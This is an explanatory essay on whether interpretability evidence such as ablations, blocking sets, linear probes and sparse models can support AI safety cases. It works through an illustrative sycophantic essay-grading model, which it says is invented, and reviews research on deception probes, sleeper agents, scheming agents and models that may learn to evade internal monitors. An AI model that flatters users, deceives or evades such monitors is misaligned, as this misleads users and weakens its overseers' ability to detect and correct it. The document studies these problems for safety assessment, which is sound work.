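| Sufficient set | These parts can produce the behavior on the stated inputs | Removing them would stop the behavior | The type of ablation, and whether the intact model uses these parts |
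| Blocking set | Removing exactly this set stops the behavior on the stated inputs | The behavior can't return on other inputs or after more training | The developer removed the parts together, and random sets don't have the same effect |
| Confidence interval | The average score or failure rate lies within a stated range | No serious failure exists | The tests are independent and resemble real use, and the score measures the behavior |
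| Coverage share | The explanation accounts for a stated share of a stated total | The remainder is harmless | The share comes from a test, and the total concerns the output |
| Proved bound | The error can't exceed a limit under the stated conditions | The limit holds for other inputs or after the weights change | The proof covers the right property and the inputs that matter |
| Heuristic estimate | A rare failure probably has about this frequency | The frequency can't be higher | The parts treated as independent really are independent |

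Most safety cases need several kinds of internal evidence together, such as a blocking set and a confidence interval for the effect of removing it. A coverage share is the weakest support for a claim about harm.

### Assessing the edited essay model

The developer of the essay model tested the 24-head edit on 500 prompts, and flattery fell from 30% to 1%. An assessor should first ask whether the developer used those prompts to choose the heads. If so, the result probably overstates the edit's effect, and the assessment needs a test on new conversations.

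The word "removed" is also too strong, because it implies that the edited model never flatters anyone, which no sample can show. The company decides that a flattery rate below 1% is acceptable, and the assessor sets the other pass marks before seeing any results. The results in the table are also invented.

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 new conversations of up to ten turns about weak essays | At most 20 with flattery | 12 |
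| Another 3,000, with a notice that this is a test | Rate within 0.5 percentage points of the first, including sampling error | 10 |
| 200 replies that people have labeled as flattery | The automated judge catches at least 80%, allowing for sampling error | 178 (89%) |
| The same edit to 19 random sets of 24 heads in the same layers | The chosen set reduces flattery more than every random set | 29.6 points, against 3 for the best random set |
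| 3,000 conversations about good essays | The model praises at least 85%, allowing for sampling error | 2,640 (88%) |
| Prediction loss on ordinary text | Rises by at most 0.02 nats | 0.01 |
| 300 conversations of 30 turns or more about weak essays | None with flattery | 27 |

The 1% limit sets the first pass mark at no more than 20 failures in 3,000 independent conversations. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.97% with 20 failures and slightly above 1% with 21. With 12 failures, the bound is 0.65%. To be independent, the conversations have to cover different essays and situations.

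The assessor has to adjust this bound because the automated judge may miss some flattery. Allowing for sampling error, the judge detects at least about 85% of flattering replies, which raises the bound to $0.65/0.85$, or about 0.8%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure has at least 90% confidence. This figure holds only if the judge detects flattery from the edited model as well as it did when its detection rate was measured. The edited model might flatter more subtly, so people should read a random sample of the replies the judge cleared.

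If the chosen heads were no better than random ones, they would beat all 19 random sets only 5% of the time. The good essays are included to detect a model that criticizes everything, since such a model would have a flattery rate of zero.

Developers often report an average score instead of a count of failures. In its audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two AI investigators to explore about 2,100 scenarios each and reported an average sycophancy score with a 95% confidence interval. The model was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. The average is useful for comparing models, but the company can't use it to determine how often flattery occurs. Both investigators used the same scenarios, so the roughly 4,100 investigations aren't independent.

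In this assessment, students will use the ablated model, so the assessor can measure its behavior directly. The assessor looks inside the model to judge how well the result will hold in situations the tests didn't cover.

The edited model fails the test on long conversations, where it flatters students 9% of the time. The developer runs conditional co-ablation on those conversations, with the 24 edited heads as the primary set, and finds 11 other heads that have become more important since the edit. Editing these as well reduces flattery in long conversations to 2%, which is still too high, and reduces praise for good essays to 70%. The developer keeps only the original edit, and the company limits conversations to ten turns.

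The assessor can then allow the following wording:

> With 24 named heads held at their average outputs, this version of the model flatters students in fewer than 0.8% of conversations about weak essays that last up to ten turns. This bound holds with at least 90% confidence for conversations like those tested. In conversations of 30 turns or more, the measured rate was 9%.

The developer can't say it has removed the tendency, or that the 24 heads are the only ones that produce flattery. It also can't extend the claim to conversations of 11 to 29 turns, which nobody tested. The company has to enforce the ten-turn limit in its software and repeat the tests if the developer updates or retrains the model.

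### Testing whether the decision-maker understands the case

A company executive could approve this wording without understanding why it excludes long conversations. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that assessors also examine the decision-maker's understanding. Writing a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is less true when companies are in a hurry and AI can produce documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

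Their method has two parts. The first is a written basis for the decision, which covers the system and where it will run, the safety argument, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. It must show that the argument is consistent, rests on facts, and either agrees with outside knowledge or explains why it doesn't. It must also list its "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that aren't strictly true but may be true enough for the purpose. In the essay example, "these heads produce flattery" is a felicitous falsehood because it is accurate enough to describe the edit in short conversations, but not to predict what happens in long ones.

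In the second part, the decision-maker personally claims to understand that basis well enough to decide. For each of the four subjects, they must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also lists what they do not understand and whether it matters. An assessor of the essay model might ask the executive to predict what would happen if the company dropped the ten-turn limit, or to name a result that should reverse the decision.

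Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two scenarios. In the first, a fictional robotics company considers using an AI coding agent that might be scheming, and the analysis starts from Google DeepMind's safety case. They found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers don't currently provide one. The second scenario used the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher.

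Working through the scenarios led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision, which suggests that the written part is useful. They devised tests for the personal statement but haven't given them to anyone, so it isn't yet known whether the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a case from one who has only read it.

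## Judging the argument that diffuse behavior defeats such a safety case

In the essay example, the edited model still flattered students in long conversations, and 11 other heads had become more important since the edit. A skeptic might expect this with any behavior that enough parts can produce, and conclude that internal evidence can't support a safety case. The argument runs as follows:

1. A safety case has to show that a dangerous behavior is absent from the model, or that the developer has removed it.
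2. Showing this requires finding every part of the model that can produce the behavior.
3. Nobody can find every part when the behavior is diffuse and redundant.
4. A safety case that relies on internal evidence therefore fails.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but even the best-known critics of interpretability don't hold all of them.

### What the critics and defenders claim

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that researchers will keep missing things. Important features can be spread across many neurons, tools such as sparse autoencoders have errors, and nobody has a ground truth to check explanations against. Models also seem to contain many rare, odd heuristics and half-learned behaviors alongside their cleaner structure. Researchers may find evidence of a deception circuit, but to show that a model has none, they would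 have to know they hadn't overlooked one. Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough.

His conclusion is narrower than the skeptic's. He argues against a view he once held, that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doubts that tests of outward behavior can achieve that either. He still wants interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

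In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott object to the search for mechanisms itself. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, whose overall behavior comes from huge numbers of weak connections. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp may be a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Shortening the explanation also discards the edge cases, where the risks often are.

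Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some internal evidence. They favor representation engineering, which identifies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the circuits behind them.

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for looking inside models. He argues that outward behavior is unreliable evidence when looking for deceit, much as you can't identify a terrorist just by asking. His long-term goal is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, which he thought at the time was likely within five to ten years.

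### Does a safety case have to show absence?

An inability argument requires that the model lack the dangerous behavior, but a control argument can succeed even if the model has it, as long as the safeguards catch it in time.

Amodei's brain scan doesn't have to prove absence either. He writes that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the medium-sized model's concepts. He still calls progress "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

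He also describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, and they didn't need a complete list of the model's parts. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such an investigation would miss a flaw that nobody had planted.

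Requiring proof of absence would also rule out behavioral evidence, because no number of clean tests can exclude a rare failure. Someone could consistently hold that no developer should release a model without such proof, but that position would apply equally to a model in which each behavior came from a single neuron.

If a safety case doesn't need proof, an internal check should be judged by how much it adds to the other evidence. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$. If the internal check misses every model that the behavioral tests miss, the figure stays at 20% and the check adds nothing. This is why Nanda values a layer whose errors are not closely correlated with those of the other layers, even if it is no more accurate. Amodei's point about deceit gives some reason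 to expect a low correlation, since a model that controls what it says may have less control over its activations.

### Reading a behavior without finding its parts

A developer can sometimes detect a behavior without knowing which components produce it. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. One of the simplest, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as a baseline for detecting deception, is the mass-mean probe. The researcher records activations from deceptive and truthful answers and subtracts one average from the other:

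$$w = \mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{truthful}} .$$

For a new activation $h$, the probe computes $\langle w, h\rangle$ and flags the answer if it exceeds a threshold. The researcher needs labeled examples but no list of heads or neurons. Because the residual stream is a sum, the probe measures the total even if 500 heads each contribute only a little.

Redundancy can make a signal easier to read and harder to remove. Suppose 25 components each have an output of 1 when the model is deceiving someone and 0 when it isn't, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that reads one component and flags values above 0.5 is wrong 31% of the time. Averaging all 25 reduces the noise to 0.2 and the error rate to 0.6%. A monitor that averages only ten of them is wrong 6% of the time. But a developer who wants to block the signal may have to find all 25, because any component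 left over could pass it on.

The advantage for reading shrinks if the components share their noise. With a correlation of 0.2 between the noise in each pair, averaging all 25 components still leaves an error rate of 15%.

Researchers can test how redundantly a model encodes something by training a linear probe, deleting the direction it uses from the activations, and training another probe on what remains. If the new probe still works, the information was present in more than one direction. *Caught in the Act* (2025) applies this method to deceptive arguments written by models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A monitor needs only one working probe, but erasing the information requires repeating these steps until no new probe works.

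Probes have had some success in detecting the kind of trait that safety cases are about. In 2025, Apollo Research reported that a detector built from linear probes identified strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy in its tests. Barez and colleagues describe similar success with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. Standard behavioral evaluations missed the hidden behavior, but researchers could detect it from the models' activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

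A probe can be highly accurate in a test and still not be enough on its own. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 100 out of a million replies are deceptive. It will flag 95 deceptive replies and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged replies will be deceptive. The probe can still be useful if a slower, more resource-intensive check examines the replies it flags, which is how Nanda suggests using probes. The two checks together will still miss the five deceptive replies that the probe didn't flag.

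A probe may also detect that the conversation is about lying, or some accidental feature of the training examples, instead of the model's own deception. Barez and colleagues warn that monitors can become much less accurate on unfamiliar inputs and that capable models may learn to evade internal checks. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes reached 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models.

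The second premise is therefore false for monitoring. A probe can detect a diffuse behavior even if we can't fully explain what produces it, but it can't show that the behavior will never occur.

### When one direction seems to be enough

Refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, is an important test case because it is a real safety behavior in full-sized language models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that a single direction in the activations was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in the models studied. This suggests that a direction can describe a behavior compactly even if many components contribute to it.

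Later studies found more structure. In all the models they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal. Their cosine similarities were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Several refusal components remained after ablation. The paper attributes this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others that affect how the model refuses in each category.

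These results show that researchers can stop most of a behavior in a test without finding everything related to it. They don't mean that the original intervention had no effect. The original claim of necessity holds for the tested requests and intervention, like the claims about blocking sets in earlier sections.

Research on refusal also provides evidence that a model's internal assessment can persist when the behavior that depends on it fails. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. The model could still represent a request as harmful when its refusal was suppressed. A monitor that reads the harmfulness representation might therefore still give a warning after refusal has failed.

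The same separation is a problem when the goal is to remove knowledge or a harmful tendency. Barez and colleagues warn that methods for erasing a concept may leave some of the capability accessible through certain prompts, with no sign that the erasure was incomplete. They also describe a hypothetical safety report that lists a deception circuit as removed, although a backup pathway emerged after the removal. The IOI backups show that such compensation is possible, but not how common it is for dangerous behaviors.

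A developer can avoid the problem by claiming only that an edit stops the behavior on specified inputs. Supporting that claim doesn't require finding every part that could produce the behavior.

### From narrow tasks to deception

The argument from complexity is weaker than it appears because a safety case usually has to explain only one behavior well enough to support a particular claim, not the whole model. A behavior can also involve many parts and still have a short explanation, as the proof about modular addition showed.

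Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument about edge cases. The IOI circuit usually failed to reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes, and many safety claims are about unusual answers.

Most of the circuits in earlier sections also come from tasks with one correct next word. Deception can unfold over a long conversation, take many forms, and depend on what the model knows about the listener. It has no obvious equivalent of the margin between "Mary" and "John". Researchers can still define a score for deception, but the resulting circuit explains the score and may miss forms of deception that the score doesn't capture.

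Evidence from larger models is mixed. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The studies of refusal are more encouraging because researchers found a compact way to change a broad behavior across many requests. But developers deliberately train chat models to refuse, using many examples, and a deceptive tendency that arose by accident might not be organized the same way.

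Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of a model's structure rather than its long tail. If he is right, finding the main mechanism may be easier than the skeptic expects. This would help researchers detect deception, but they would still have to rule out other mechanisms before claiming that a model can't deceive.

The results on small models prove that trained networks can contain backups, counterweights and interchangeable circuits, so a safety case can't assume that they are absent. Because these results don't show how many such parts a large model has for deception, assuming that the 11 name movers and backups are typical would be just as wrong as assuming that one direction explains everything.

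### Training models to be less diffuse

Another reply to the skeptic is that diffuse computation is partly a product of training, so developers could train models differently. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, show how it can arise in a controlled experiment. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, but let only the eight most active in each block fire at each token. They then trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse blocks.

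When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 of the ordinary block's neurons accounted for 80% of its response. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each ordinary neuron's activity. Compressing the same computation into fewer neurons was enough to spread and mix its parts.

A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes a related problem in which features that share a limited space can appear to have strong connections that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behavior. If researchers could identify these "interference weights", they might be able to remove them and recover a sparser model.

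In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the connections themselves sparse. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations.

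At the same prediction loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models. The circuits could do the tasks on their own, and ablating them severely damaged the full models' performance. One circuit, which chooses the right quotation mark to close a string, has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Researchers also used their explanation of another circuit to predict a failure. This circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. A very long list should dilute this average and lead the model to close too few brackets. The intact sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score because it confirms a prediction about an unedited model.

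*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, which isn't true of dense models.

### Small circuits that leave other routes open

Sparse training doesn't guarantee that a small circuit is the right explanation. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main result in two-layer models, then tested the pruning method on a meaningless task: predicting "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The circuit for a sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes.

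Drori also pruned a model 100 times on a simplified IOI task. The training prompts always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the wrong name and choosing the opposite gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time on such prompts. Most of these experiments used zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. Drori criticizes the pruning method but doesn't show that sparse training is a mistake.

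Korznikov and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and what happened when they ablated them. They used 16 prompts that the model completed confidently, such as "She brushed her hair and looked in the", which it completed with "mirror". On 15 of the prompts, a circuit of at most 50 MLP neurons kept at least 95% of the answer's probability when they set all other MLP neurons to zero. The median circuit had 12 neurons. The table shows how much of the probability remained when they ablated the circuit instead.

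| Answer | Neurons needed for 95% | Left after ablating them | Left after ablating a 20-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| voice | 5 | 33.1% | 5.7% |
| read | 10 | 59.6% | 37.8% |
| eat | 11 | 19.8% | 14.2% |
| treasure | 12 | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| cry | 15 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Sparsity made it easy to find a mechanism sufficient for the behavior, but it did not make the behavior easy to remove. For "mirror", three neurons were almost enough to reproduce the prediction, but removing them hardly affected it. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. For "mirror" and "read", ablating a circuit of up to 50 neurons never reduced the prediction's probability to a fifth of its original value.

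The median of 12 is also less remarkable because small sufficient sets aren't unique to sparse models. In an ordinary dense model, Oskin found sets with a median of eight components that could produce the original token. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Oskin required only that the same token come first and ablated components at only one position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons were as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as autoencoder features. Some of the apparent spread depends on which units researchers count.

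The clearer benefit was that people could understand the neurons. Korznikov and colleagues asked a language model to describe each of 100 neurons, then predict from the description alone when that neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What sparsity costs

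The dense model in that comparison needed only an eighth as many MLP neurons as the sparse one. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires MLP blocks about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. This is a moderate increase in width, but they measured it only in five-layer models trained on children's stories.

Zeroing weights takes far more compute. Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. They write that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities, and they had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) decomposes the weights of an existing model to avoid the compute needed to train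 a sparse one.

Gao and colleagues suggest a different way to limit the cost. A developer could train a sparse model to track a dense one on a single important subject, such as deception, and use the sparse model as evidence in a safety case. "Bridges" translate each model's activations into those of the other. In an early test, they changed a feature in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the other mark.

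This shows that the two models share some usable structure, but that isn't enough for a safety case. Two networks can produce the same outputs with different algorithms, as Barez and colleagues point out, so finding no deception circuit in the sparse model wouldn't show that the dense one has none.

Complex traits may also remain complicated in sparse form. Commenting on leogao's announcement of the research, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviors to be extremely large, and they acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

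### Which version of the argument stands

The broad argument fails because a safety case can use internal evidence without proving that a behavior is absent. A probe can help a monitor catch a diffuse behavior, and an internal investigation can find a flaw that behavioral tests missed. A developer can also show that a specific edit reduces a behavior on stated inputs. Each claim needs its own tests, but none requires a complete list of the parts that could produce the behavior.

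A narrower version of the argument holds. In today's language models, finding and removing circuits can't establish that a dangerous behavior is absent everywhere or can't return. The sparse models show that redundancy matters more here than the number of parts. A behavior that depended on 1,000 neurons with no substitutes would be easier to remove permanently than one that needed only three neurons but had an unknown number of substitutes for them.

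Researchers could in principle overcome this limitation by proving a useful worst-case bound for a whole language model. They could then certify that a behavior is absent over a stated range of inputs, even if many of its possible causes remained unexplained. Until they can do so, a developer can't establish that a behavior is absent by searching for circuits.
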